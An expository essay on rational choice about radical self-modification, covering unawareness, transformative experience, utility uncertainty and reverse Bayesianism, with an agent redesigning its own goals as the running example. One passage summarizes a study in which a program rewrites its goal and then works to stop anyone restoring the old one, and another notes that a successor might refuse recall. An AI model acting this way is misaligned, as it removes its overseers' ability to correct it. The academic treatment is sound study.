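# Rational choice about radical self-modification when outcomes cannot be fully conceived

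## What makes choosing to change oneself different from an ordinary gamble

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses based on beliefs and values, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Most textbook examples concern the world outside the agent, such as bets, investments or whether to carry an umbrella. But an agent can also change its own beliefs, values, abilities or decision procedure, which is called self-modification. For example, a person can take a drug that alters temperament, and a program with access to its own code can rewrite it.

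Suppose an agent can redesign how it sets and weighs its goals. It can keep its present design, try the redesign while keeping a copy of the old design so that it can go back, or adopt the redesign permanently. Permanent adoption saves the resources a trial would use and brings any benefits sooner, but the agent no longer has a copy of the old design to restore.

A decision theorist would start with a table whose rows are the acts open to the agent and whose columns are states, the ways the world might be that affect the result. Each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state.

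| | Redesign works as intended | Redesign impairs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep present design | No change | No change |
| Reversible trial | Benefit, less the cost of the trial | Temporary harm, then restoration |
| Permanent adoption | Full benefit | Lasting harm |

The agent then gives each state a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

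EU(a) = P(s₁ | a) · U(a, s₁) + P(s₂ | a) · U(a, s₂) + …

Here P(s₁ | a) is the probability of state s₁ given that the agent does a. If the act does not affect which state holds, this equals P(s₁). The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Calculating expected utility works well for an ordinary gamble. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus in Australia. She is 90 per cent confident that the moth will eat it. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to a dead cactus, 0 to a thriving one, and −1 to a thriving cactus plus a wasted effort (the utilities are invented for illustration). Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9, against 0 for doing nothing. Releasing it has the higher expected utility whenever the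 probability that it will eat the cactus is above one in eleven.

One argument for maximizing expected utility is that, over a long run of independent repetitions, it is close to what the agent will actually get on average. A more general argument is that if an agent's ranking of its options meets certain consistency conditions (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), then a theorem shows that it ranks them as if by expected utility. Neither argument carries over easily to the redesign. The agent adopts a permanent redesign only once, so there is no long run. The consistency argument assumes a known list of outcomes and a single set of preferences, and an agent considering a redesign may have neither.

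### Outcomes the agent cannot list

The conservationist's table has a gap. The moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. She has not judged this unlikely; it has simply never entered her reasoning. (The real release, in the 1920s, did clear the cactus. Some other biological pest controls in Australia turned out worse.)

Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Otherwise the agent is unaware of it. People can be unaware of a possibility because they lack a concept, as early industrialists lacked the concept of a global greenhouse effect, or because they are absent-minded. They can also be unaware of good possibilities. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the alternative was imported coal, and the people who chose hydropower did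 not know that coal's contribution to the greenhouse effect was one of the best reasons for their choice.

Economists separate unawareness from two milder kinds of ignorance, risk and ambiguity. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) explains the differences by extending a distinction usually credited to the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, an agent can conceive of all the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, it can conceive of them all but has trouble attaching probabilities. Under unawareness, it cannot conceive of them all. An agent considering a redesign of itself faces risk if it knows from many earlier redesigns how often memory suffers. It faces ambiguity if it can name memory loss as a danger but has no basis for estimating the probability. It is unaware if the redesign will affect it in some way it has no notion of, and more data on memory loss will not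 help.

Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it probability zero, even though an unaware agent acts as if the possibility did not exist. An agent that gives an event probability zero must give its negation probability one and, as Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, would then bet everything it owned on that negation. An agent unaware of the event has no such confidence, because it is also unaware of the negation.

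The difference shows up in behaviour. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, imagines a person buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Three contracts are on offer, identical except for clauses buried in the small print:

- Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit.
- Under contract 2 the seller bears it.
- Under contract 3 the seller bears it, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens.

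A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but not between 2 and 3, since she thinks contract 3 just means paying more. A buyer who is certain the lawsuit will happen is indifferent between 2 and 3 but prefers either to 1. Only a buyer who has never thought of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three. The example needs the small print because openly offering her a bet on the lawsuit would make her aware of it.

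An agent deciding whether to redesign itself cannot fix an incomplete decision table by adding a column for "everything else" and assigning it a probability of zero, because that would mean being certain that its list of possibilities was already complete.

### Two ways for the list to grow

Awareness growth happens when an agent comes to entertain a possibility that it could not consider before. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate its two basic forms with a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat. At first the tenant considers only whether the rent will go up, or stay the same or fall. The tenant then realizes that the landlord might sell, making the flat unavailable at any rent. This is expansion, because the new possibility falls outside all those considered before and adds a column to the table. Later the tenant hears that interest rates may rise, which matters to anyone with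 a mortgage. This is refinement, because it splits each outcome of buying in two, one with higher interest rates and one without. The three outcomes of buying become six, which are consistent with the old descriptions but more specific.

Whether a discovery refines or expands an agent's table can depend on what the agent originally had in mind. If the conservationist's state "the moth eats the cactus" left open whether the moth would also become a pest, then discovering that danger refines her table. If she had implicitly assumed that the moth was harmless, the discovery expands it. The same uncertainty arises when an agent considers redesigning itself and lists the state "works as intended". It may be unclear whether the agent meant this to include a version of itself that does everything it hoped for but has lost interest in its old projects.

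### Suspecting that something is missing

An agent may not suspect that its list of possibilities is incomplete. Its unawareness then plays no part in its deliberation, so no rule for handling unknown possibilities can help it at the time. Or it may suspect that something is missing without being able to say what, which some economists call "conscious unawareness". According to Steele and Stefánsson, an agent can reasonably suspect this when the situation is new or when it exceeds a level of complexity above which the agent has overlooked things before. Both would usually be true of a radical redesign.

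An agent can know that there are things it has not thought of, but it cannot know that it is unaware of a particular event, since naming the event would end the unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that, as a result, the standard table cannot represent an agent that is unaware of anything, and Schipper restates the proof in a few lines. Suppose an agent is unaware of an event E. Then it is also unaware of its own unawareness of E. Being unaware of something includes not knowing that one does not know it, so the agent does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. But an agent never knows, in any state, that it is unaware of E, and in standard models an agent knows whatever is true in every state. The agent therefore does know that it does not know that it is unaware of E, which is a contradiction. Theorists have responded by dropping the single fixed list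 of states. Several of their models use a family of lists, some richer than others, and the agent's awareness determines which list it reasons with.

For an agent that does suspect a gap, Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to the table, for a catch-all event meaning "something I have not thought of". Whether the agent can sensibly put numbers in that column is a separate question, but an observer can detect the suspicion from the agent's choices. Steele and Stefánsson report Piermont's result that an agent expects its awareness to grow if and only if it will pay to postpone a choice even when every plan it can conceive of is already available. Those plans include ones of the form "if this happens, do that", so an agent that thought its list of possibilities was complete would have no reason to wait.

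### When the choice changes the judge

Even if an agent could list every possible outcome, it would face another difficulty. The expected utility formula uses the agent's utilities and probabilities at the moment of choice, but redesigning its goals replaces those utilities, and redesigning how it reasons may replace the probabilities too.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that decision theory suited middle-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics suits middle-sized objects, but might fail for very big ones. A note in *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had foreseen, and was happy. The result was a loss by his old preferences but a gain by his new ones. His forecast was accurate, so better information would not have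 settled the matter for him. On whether he chose rightly, Ullmann-Margalit writes, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

Every choice changes a person a little, and ordinary learning constantly changes beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit's earlier essay *Opting* therefore limits the problem to choices that bring a sharp break in a person's beliefs and utilities, and that the person recognises as such when making them. Accidents do not count, however much they change someone, because nobody chooses them.

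In practice, a choice that may change a person's values often also has possible outcomes that the person cannot list in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that experiences such as becoming a parent teach things that nobody could know beforehand and may also change a person's values, and that the usual principles of rational choice then give no guidance. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, reject that conclusion but agree that the ignorance is unusual. On their reading, prospective parents do not know what the possible outcomes are, let alone which one they will get. New parents may discover a kind of tiredness that they had never recognised, one that still lets them function reasonably well (an expansion). Or they may find that their enjoyment of other people's company now depends on how sociable their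 child is (a refinement).

### When there is no way back

Every choice is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. Sunstein identifies two more useful senses of irreversibility. The first is loss of flexibility. If an agent will know more later, it can be worth giving something up now to keep later choices open, and the value of keeping them open is called option value. The second is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. Only loss of flexibility supports a general premium on precaution. Irreplaceable loss affects how we should think about what is at stake, but Sunstein draws no particular policy from it. A permanent redesign might involve both, since the agent gives up the chance to act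 on what it later learns and may also lose a character that nobody could rebuild.

Ullmann-Margalit calls a step irreversible if going back is impossible or prohibitively burdensome, a definition that works for choices about oneself. But these choices are complicated in a way that choices about moths or power plants are not, because someone whose core has changed may no longer want to go back. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the idea of going back on the decision may then be meaningless.

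An artificial agent might even prevent others from reversing the change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that is fully satisfied whatever happens. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old goal. The change may therefore be permanent even if the stored copy of the old design is intact and the means of restoring it still work. So the trial in the three-way choice is reversible only if the redesigned agent will be willing to go back, or if someone else can make it go back.

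### Building a successor

An agent can also leave itself unchanged and hand its work to a successor, a new agent that it builds or chooses. In the formal model that Everitt and colleagues use, this differs little from self-modification. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet. Each action has two parts, a move in the outside world and a choice of the policy that will select the next action. An agent that always picks its current policy again does not modify itself. Neither does a program that merely learns from experience, because it follows one policy throughout, and that policy already includes how to respond to what it learns. An agent that picks a different policy has in effect chosen which agent acts next, and the mathematics is the same whether the new policy runs in the old body or a new one.

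The maker of a successor therefore faces the same three difficulties. It may be unable to list what the successor will do, especially if it builds the successor to find options it could not find itself. The successor will judge its own later choices by its own values, which may differ from the maker's by design or by mistake. The maker may also be unable to recall the successor, which might refuse to be recalled. Unlike an agent that rewrites itself, the maker may still exist afterwards with its old values and be able to judge the result and object, but this advantage is worth little if it has already given up the power to act on its objections.

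## Whether such a choice can be rational at all

Two philosophers have argued that expected utility cannot guide a choice that remakes the chooser. Ullmann-Margalit thought the problem was that the chooser's values change. L. A. Paul, in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), put more weight on what the chooser cannot know beforehand. Many of Paul's critics answer that the chooser has more evidence than she allows, such as reports from people who have already changed. That answer may help prospective parents but be useless to an agent considering a redesign that nobody has tried.

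### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit held that decision theory also fails for tiny decisions. One example is a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes (Oxford University Press, 2021). Because the shopper has no reason to prefer any one box, deliberating would be a mistake, and the shopper simply picks one.

Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean a knowing, irreversible choice to change one's core, and said the option not taken casts a lingering shadow. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) gives the example of Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. People can also change deeply without opting. Some convert, and *Big Decisions* counts joining or leaving the communist movement as conversion, along with religious conversion. Others drift into a new life by small steps and never face the change as a single decision.

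She argued that someone who opts cannot do so by maximizing expected utility, because the choice replaces their utility function and leaves them without a stable one. In her view, people make such choices without sufficient reasons, as a kind of leap. This conclusion is too strong, because a person about to opt still has utilities at that moment, and standard decision theory uses only those. The man who feared that fatherhood would make him boring could have calculated with his old preferences and stayed childless. But that calculation would not have settled whether he should give any weight to the preferences he would have as a father.

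According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Ullmann-Margalit also thought people could at least opt reasonably, by making the break smaller and keeping a way out. For example, a couple thinking of marriage might live together first.

### The vampire and the parent

Paul's best-known example is an offer from Dracula. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019), Dracula appears at midnight and gives someone a single chance to become a vampire permanently. The person has already interviewed several vampires, who all recommend it. A friend who has become a vampire says that only vampires can understand the value of being one, but promises that the person will be very happy. However, vampires are not known for honesty, and the bite may have changed what they want. In the 2014 book, the person also has a neighbour who was a vegetarian until a vampire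 bit her against her will, and who now loves being a vampire. She may have discovered that it is a good life, or the bite may have changed her standards.

Paul distinguishes two kinds of change. In an epistemically transformative experience, a person learns something they could learn only by having that experience. Her example is Frank Jackson's fictional Mary, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and who learns what seeing red is like when she first sees it. A personally transformative experience changes someone's core preferences or sense of who they are. Tasting Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, is usually only epistemically transformative. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for a change of both kinds. An agent that gave itself a new sense and kept its goals would undergo an epistemic change, while swapping one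 well-understood goal for another would be a personal change.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) uses parenthood as a realistic case, arguing that people without children are in Mary's position. Looking after a nephew teaches them how to change a nappy but not what it is like to have a child of their own. They cannot tell whether they will feel joy or despair, or whether they will still care as much about their careers.

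Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out her reasoning in four premises:

1. Some choices include an option that may lead to an epistemically transformative experience.
2. Nobody knows what such an experience is like before having it.
3. Someone who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally judge its subjective value, meaning the value to them of living through it.
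4. Someone who cannot judge the subjective value of an outcome cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to it.

If all four premises are true, nobody can choose rationally in these cases. Paul defends the third by arguing that a value assigned in ignorance is a guess, even if it turns out to be right. She defends the fourth against the suggestion that the chooser could use a rule designed for ignorance, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires the chooser to rank the outcomes first. A cautious diner can do this when choosing steak over strange seafood, but someone who has never eaten anything like Vegemite cannot do it when deciding whether to try some. Paul adds that the unknown experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the chooser does know about, such as the cost.

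Paul thinks that people cannot rationally decide to have a child by imagining what it would be like and assigning values to what they imagine. In a passage from her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she rejects the stronger claim that they can never make this decision rationally. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) traces her conclusion to three assumptions: that a rational chooser actually reasons from values and probabilities to a choice, that the felt quality of the outcome matters to the choice, and that people must judge that quality by imagining it.

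### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes that we can still choose rationally if we "choose based on whether we want to discover who we'll become" (quoted from her book in The Marginalian, 2017). She calls the value of this discovery revelatory value, and it does not depend on whether the new life is pleasant. Someone can therefore rationally accept Dracula's offer if they want to make that discovery, or refuse it if they don't.

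Few philosophers have accepted Paul's appeal to revelatory value. Villiger reports three main objections. First, if an unknown experience can outweigh every other consideration, Paul needs to explain why it cannot outweigh revelatory value too. Second, it is unclear what sort of value revelatory value is. If it comes from how the discovery feels, the chooser cannot know it in advance. If it does not, Paul has no reason to treat it differently from the other known considerations, which she thinks are insufficient. Third, it does not help someone choose between two transformative options, since both offer a discovery.

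These objections are damaging for an agent with a lot to lose. Suppose one redesign might leave the agent unable to reason and another could do no worse than waste an afternoon. Both would reveal something, and curiosity alone gives the agent no reason to treat them differently. The agent can value curiosity among other things, but it must then weigh curiosity against the possible harm, which requires the kind of estimate Paul says it cannot make.

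The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different starting point, proposed by the philosopher Agnes Callard. On her account, someone learning to appreciate wine has only a dim idea of what there is to appreciate but can act on provisional reasons that become clearer along the way. These reasons give the learner a direction, which curiosity alone does not. The account suits gradual change better than sudden change, such as becoming a vampire from a single bite.

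### Evidence from those who have already changed

Dougherty and colleagues reject Paul's third premise. They argue that people can know how valuable an experience is without knowing what it is like. Their example is the Mystery Closet, a free fairground attraction. Thousands of visitors have had an experience inside that was new to them, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary, a prospective visitor, can rationally go in even though she has no idea what will happen. Most people can likewise judge that torture would be terrible without having undergone it.

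Besides testimony, they describe two other sources of evidence, behaviour and similarity. Anyone can see from its behaviour that a dog racing along a beach is enjoying itself, even without knowing what it is like to be a dog. And if Mary has hated every intensely salty food she has tried, she has reason to expect to hate Vegemite.

Paul concedes something close to this. She writes that if a perfect duplicate of a person had a child and then told the person what values to assign, the person could use decision theory. But she also thinks the duplicate probably could not convey what having a child is like. So a person can learn the value of an experience without learning what it is like, and the third premise is false as a general claim. The remaining dispute is about how good the evidence is in real cases.

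The evidence on parenthood is mixed. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average, and others in which fathers, but not mothers, report higher satisfaction. She also thinks it would be bizarre to follow such figures against one's own feelings. Her example is Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable but has a child because the statistics favour it. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in this, because Anne has learned something about how well parenthood would satisfy her own preferences and has changed her mind.

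Anne should still ask whether the statistics apply to her. In an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her chance is one half. Before a transformative experience, people may not know which of their traits put them in a group with different odds.

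Villiger cites a finding that healthy people asked to imagine having paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently predict lower well-being than people with those conditions report. Villiger also reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. The results are compatible, because people may forecast their feelings about familiar outcomes badly too. Together they suggest that imagination deserves less trust than Paul's critics sometimes give it, but that transformative choices are not a special case.

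The illness finding also shows that a chooser can learn from testimony how satisfied the changed person will be, but not whether to adopt that person's standards. Patients may rate their lives highly because they have learned that illness is less bad than healthy people think, or because they now care about different things, and their ratings alone do not show which. The same problem arises with the vampire's neighbour.

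### Uncertain probabilities and uncertain utilities

Sometimes the evidence is too thin or confused to support a precise probability. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next item will be toothpaste. Some philosophers think a rational person may have a range of probabilities in such a case. Dougherty and colleagues discuss this idea without adopting it. They argue that the problem is familiar and isn't specific to new experiences.

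A range of probabilities represents the agent's ignorance accurately but may not settle the choice. Suppose a redesign is worth 10 if it goes well and −10 if it goes badly, staying the same is worth 0, and the agent's probability of success runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected utility of the redesign then runs from −4 to 4. Because that range includes values above and below 0, the agent needs a further rule to choose between the redesign and staying the same.

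John Collins suggests that people can reduce the uncertainty by looking at their own history. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, he proposes that a person who has disliked previous upheavals, both before and after they happened, may conclude that they are "neophobic" and expect to dislike the next one. Because this evidence comes from the person's own experience, relying on it is closer to the first-person choice Paul wants than relying on statistics about strangers.

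Richard Pettigrew's reply is to treat the chooser's utilities as one more thing to be uncertain about. The chooser lists several utility functions that they might turn out to have, written u₁, u₂ and so on, and uses evidence to give each a probability. The expected utility of an act is then a sum over states of the world and utility functions together:

EU(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(sᵢ and uⱼ | a) · uⱼ(a, sᵢ)

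Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to acquiring values by which the redesign is worth 10, and 0.4 to acquiring values by which it is worth −5. The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is higher than the utility of staying the same, 0.

Yoaav Isaacs objects that averaging different utility functions is mathematically ill defined. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, like the choice between metres and feet. In the example, dividing every number in the first function by 10 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But the redesign is now worth 1 by that function, and the sum becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4, which reverses the recommendation although nothing about the agent has changed.

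The agent can avoid this if it has a common scale. When it expects only to learn something new, it can assume that its attitude to familiar things will stay the same, and assign two familiar outcomes the same utilities in every utility function. When it expects its values to change radically, there may be no outcomes it can treat this way. So Pettigrew's method handles epistemic transformation fairly well, but it handles personal transformation only if there is some way to compare the utilities of different selves. He takes up that problem in later work on choosing for changing selves.

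Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson question how much the felt quality of an experience matters. According to Villiger, they call someone who values an outcome mostly by how it feels from the inside a "texture fetishist". Other people can decide about parenthood largely on grounds they already understand, such as wanting to raise a child well. Villiger sides with Paul, arguing that the unknown feeling could always outweigh such considerations. But a possible feeling that strong would matter only in proportion to its probability, and Paul needs some reason to think the probability is high. Her argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about results in the world and not about its own experience.

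### Not knowing what the outcomes are

Steele and Stefánsson diagnose Paul's cases by elimination. Risk is the normal subject of decision theory, and they do not think ambiguity is extraordinary enough to explain the cases. That leaves unawareness, which means that prospective parents do not know what the possible outcomes are. On this view, a prospective parent expects awareness growth.

Paul sets this problem aside by assuming, for simplicity, that the chooser can divide the possibilities into a complete list of suitably detailed outcomes. She argues that the values would be missing even then. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the two accounts are compatible, because a chooser may list an outcome in terms too crude to value with confidence. Their diagnosis still fits some of Paul's cases better than others. It fits a parent who discovers a kind of tiredness they had not considered when deciding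 better than it fits Mary, who can name the experience of seeing red and plan for it, and is unaware only of a feature of it that affects its value.

The diagnosis is more useful for the redesign than Paul's original argument because it also covers outcomes that nobody experiences. An agent that cares only about results can ignore what having the new design will feel like, but it may still fail to think of some things the new design will do.

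Steele and Stefánsson also argue that choice can be rational despite this ignorance. They advise the chooser to ask how someone with the same beliefs and preferences, but greater awareness, would judge each outcome. If several answers seem possible, the chooser should weight them by probability. They support this procedure with a principle called Awareness Reflection. They think the chooser can follow the procedure even when the change might also distort the chooser's values, by considering only those future selves who have become more enlightened.

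The chooser still needs evidence about how a more aware self would judge, and Steele and Stefánsson look for it in similar past decisions. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin had suggested a pessimistic rule for interventions in the environment, that surprises sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer narrower comparisons. Someone changing careers, for example, might have learned that such changes sometimes bring moderately good surprises and sometimes moderately bad ones. These comparisons make rational choice possible in principle, but the quality of the choice depends on whether the past decisions were similar.

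### The first agent to undergo a change

If nobody has ever undergone the redesign, the agent has no testimony, no statistics and no changed agents to observe. Pettigrew's formula still makes sense, but the agent has little evidence for setting the probabilities of its future utility functions. A range of probabilities that reflects this lack of evidence may be so wide that the formula favours neither option. Paul's discovery value still applies because it never depended on evidence, but for the same reason it does not help the agent tell a safe redesign from a ruinous one.

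Replies that rely on known features of the outcome are stronger. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about an experience are enough for a rational decision. Prospective parents can predict lost sleep and tighter finances, and they already know what those are like. The first agent can similarly predict that a redesign will double its memory or slow its reasoning, and can value those effects by its present standards. But it cannot predict effects it has not thought of, and carefully assessing the known ones will not reveal how large the others are.

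If an agent has modified itself twenty times and five of the changes surprised it, it has some basis for expecting surprises from the next one, as Collins would suggest, and Steele and Stefánsson too. But if none of the twenty changed its values, they may be poor evidence about a modification that would. An agent that has never modified itself has no such history to draw on.

A program may also be able to create evidence by copying itself, redesigning the copy and questioning it, though Paul dismisses the perfect duplicate as science fiction. The copy will judge the change by its new values, as the vampires do, so its approval is weak evidence for making the change. The original would learn more by checking the copy's behavior against its own present standards.

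An agent that cannot copy itself can follow Ullmann-Margalit's advice and change in small steps, using each step as evidence about the next. The speed of change also comes up in a debate among medical ethicists, described by Villiger, over whether patients can give informed consent to psychedelic therapy, which may alter their values. Some argue that they can, because psychotherapy may also change a person and nobody doubts that patients can consent to it. Others reply that psychotherapy works slowly, which presumably gives patients time to notice the change and stop.

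Small steps carry their own danger, which is drift. If the agent judges each step by the values the previous step gave it, it may approve every step and still arrive at a design it would have rejected at the start. To guard against this, it would have to keep a record of its original standards and compare each new version with them.

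## Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears: reverse Bayesianism

An agent that changes itself in small steps may notice a possibility it had never considered after taking one of them. Before it decides on the next step, it has to work out how probable the new possibility is and how to adjust its existing probabilities.

Conditionalization, the standard rule for changing beliefs, does not cover cases where someone becomes aware of a new possibility. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives the example of someone who thinks that their friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. If this person learns that Jan is not a conservative, conditionalization removes that possibility and scales up the other two until they add up to 1, which gives 3/5 and 2/5. But suppose the person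 learns nothing about Jan and instead acquires the concept of a leftist. Conditionalization gives no probability for this fourth possibility, because it can only rescale probabilities that the person already had.

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; final version 2013), the economists Karni and Vierø proposed that an agent who discovers a new possibility should reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. If one old possibility was four times as probable as another before the discovery, it should still be four times as probable afterward.

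### States built from acts and consequences

Decision theorists often take the list of states as given. Karni and Vierø instead build it from the acts the agent thinks it can perform and the consequences it thinks those acts can have. A state assigns one consequence to every act, so an agent that knew the state would know the consequence of each act. With m acts and n consequences, there are nᵐ states.

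Suppose an agent can keep its present design or adopt a new one, and thinks that either act could end in success or in impairment. There are then 2² = 4 states. In one of them, keeping the design would end in success and adopting the new one would end in impairment. Now the agent discovers a third possible consequence, indifference, in which it would lose interest in its old projects. The number of states rises to 3² = 9.

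| | Adopting: success | Adopting: impairment | Adopting: indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping: success | Old state | Old state | New state |
| Keeping: impairment | Old state | Old state | New state |
| Keeping: indifference | New state | New state | New state |

In this case, called expansion, the agent keeps the four old states and adds five in which at least one act leads to indifference. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who presumably thought about drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have listed discovering a new continent as a possible outcome.

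Discovering a new act instead causes refinement, which splits each existing state into more specific ones. If the agent realizes that it could run a reversible trial, each state must also specify what the trial would lead to. With the original two consequences, the four states become 2³ = 8, because each splits into one where the trial succeeds and one where it causes impairment. Karni and Vierø give the example of the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi produced in 1942. People already knew about electricity and explosions, and Fermi had found a new way to produce them.

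A third kind of discovery adds no new states. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. Karni and Vierø treat the link between the bowls and the disease as something the doctors could conceive of but gave probability zero. On this account, the doctors were wrongly certain that there was no link, rather than unaware of the possibility. Conditionalization cannot produce this revision either, because it never raises a probability from zero.

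### From preferences to a rule about probabilities

Karni and Vierø place conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences rather than directly on its probabilities. They prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if it had particular probabilities. To do this, they let the agent rank imaginary bets as well as real acts, where a bet assigns a lottery over consequences to each state. Before and after any discovery, the agent's preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory, and further axioms connect the two sets of preferences.

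One of these, called invariant risk preferences, requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences as it did before. If it would not accept a 10 per cent risk of impairment in return for a larger memory, learning about indifference must not make it accept that risk. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) report in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that this axiom is unnecessary because it follows from the others.

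The main axiom is awareness consistency, which covers new consequences. If the agent prefers bet f to bet g on the old states, it must still prefer f after the discovery, when both bets are extended to give the same outcome as each other in every new state. A parallel axiom, projection consistency, covers new acts, which split old states into finer ones. If two bets differ on two old states, the agent must rank them as it ranks bets that differ in the same way on the two corresponding groups of finer states.

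The rule follows in a few steps. Write π for the agent's old probabilities and π* for its new ones. After the discovery, the expected utility of each bet is a sum over old and new states, but the two bets pay the same in the new states, so those terms cancel. The agent therefore prefers f exactly when

Σ π*(s) · U(f(s)) > Σ π*(s) · U(g(s)),

where the sums run over the old states only. Before the discovery it preferred f exactly when the same inequality held with π in place of π*. Awareness consistency requires the two inequalities to agree for every pair of bets. That is possible only if the new probabilities of the old states are the old ones multiplied by a constant. So for any two old states s and t that the agent thought possible,

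π*(s) / π*(t) = π(s) / π(t).

Suppose the agent thinks that adopting the redesign would lead to success with probability 0.8 and impairment with probability 0.2. It then discovers a third possible outcome, indifference, and gives it probability 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old possibilities, so the agent multiplies each of their probabilities by 0.8. Success falls to 0.64 and impairment to 0.16, so success is still four times as probable as impairment. If the agent later learned that indifference could not happen, conditionalization would divide both numbers by 0.8 and restore the original 0.8 and 0.2. This is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism.

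A refinement does not shrink the old probabilities. If the agent discovers only that there are two kinds of success, it divides the 0.8 probability of success between them and keeps impairment at 0.2.

Karni and Vierø's proof gives the rule of reverse Bayesianism less support than it may seem to, because the axiom of awareness consistency already contains most of the conclusion. Under this axiom, a discovery cannot change how the agent compares bets on the old states, and Karni and Vierø infer relative probabilities from those comparisons. Anyone who thinks a discovery can be evidence about the old states has a reason to reject both the rule and the axiom.

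### How much the discovery receives

The rule does not determine the 0.2 given to indifference in the example. The agent could have given it 0.01, leaving 0.792 and 0.198 for the original two possibilities, or 0.9, leaving 0.08 and 0.02, and still kept their ratio at four to one.

The probability the agent gives to indifference can determine what it should do. Suppose success has utility 10, impairment −10, indifference −50 and keeping the present design 0. Before the discovery, adopting the redesign has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the agent then gives indifference probability x, the expected utility becomes 6(1 − x) − 50x = 6 − 56x. The agent should adopt the redesign if x is below about 0.107 and keep its present design if x is higher, and it obeys reverse Bayesianism in both cases.

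Karni and Vierø acknowledge this gap but deny that it is a weakness specific to their theory. Ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply an agent's starting probabilities either, and in both theories an observer can infer the missing probabilities from the agent's preferences. The comparison is fair when describing an agent whose preferences are already settled, but it doesn't help an agent that has just discovered indifference and needs a probability to form a preference.

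Chakravarty and colleagues partly fill the gap by assuming act independence, which means that what one act would lead to is no evidence about what another would lead to. The agent then needs only the probability that each act has the new consequence to calculate the rest. Suppose it learns that adopting the new design leads to indifference with probability 0.2 and that keeping the old one does so with probability 0.1. The probability that neither act would lead to indifference is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so each of the four old states keeps 72 per cent of its former probability. The state in which both acts would lead to indifference receives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The states in which only adopting would do so share 0.18, and those in which only keeping would do so share 0.08. Within each of these two groups, the agent divides the probability according to its old beliefs about what the other act would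 lead to.

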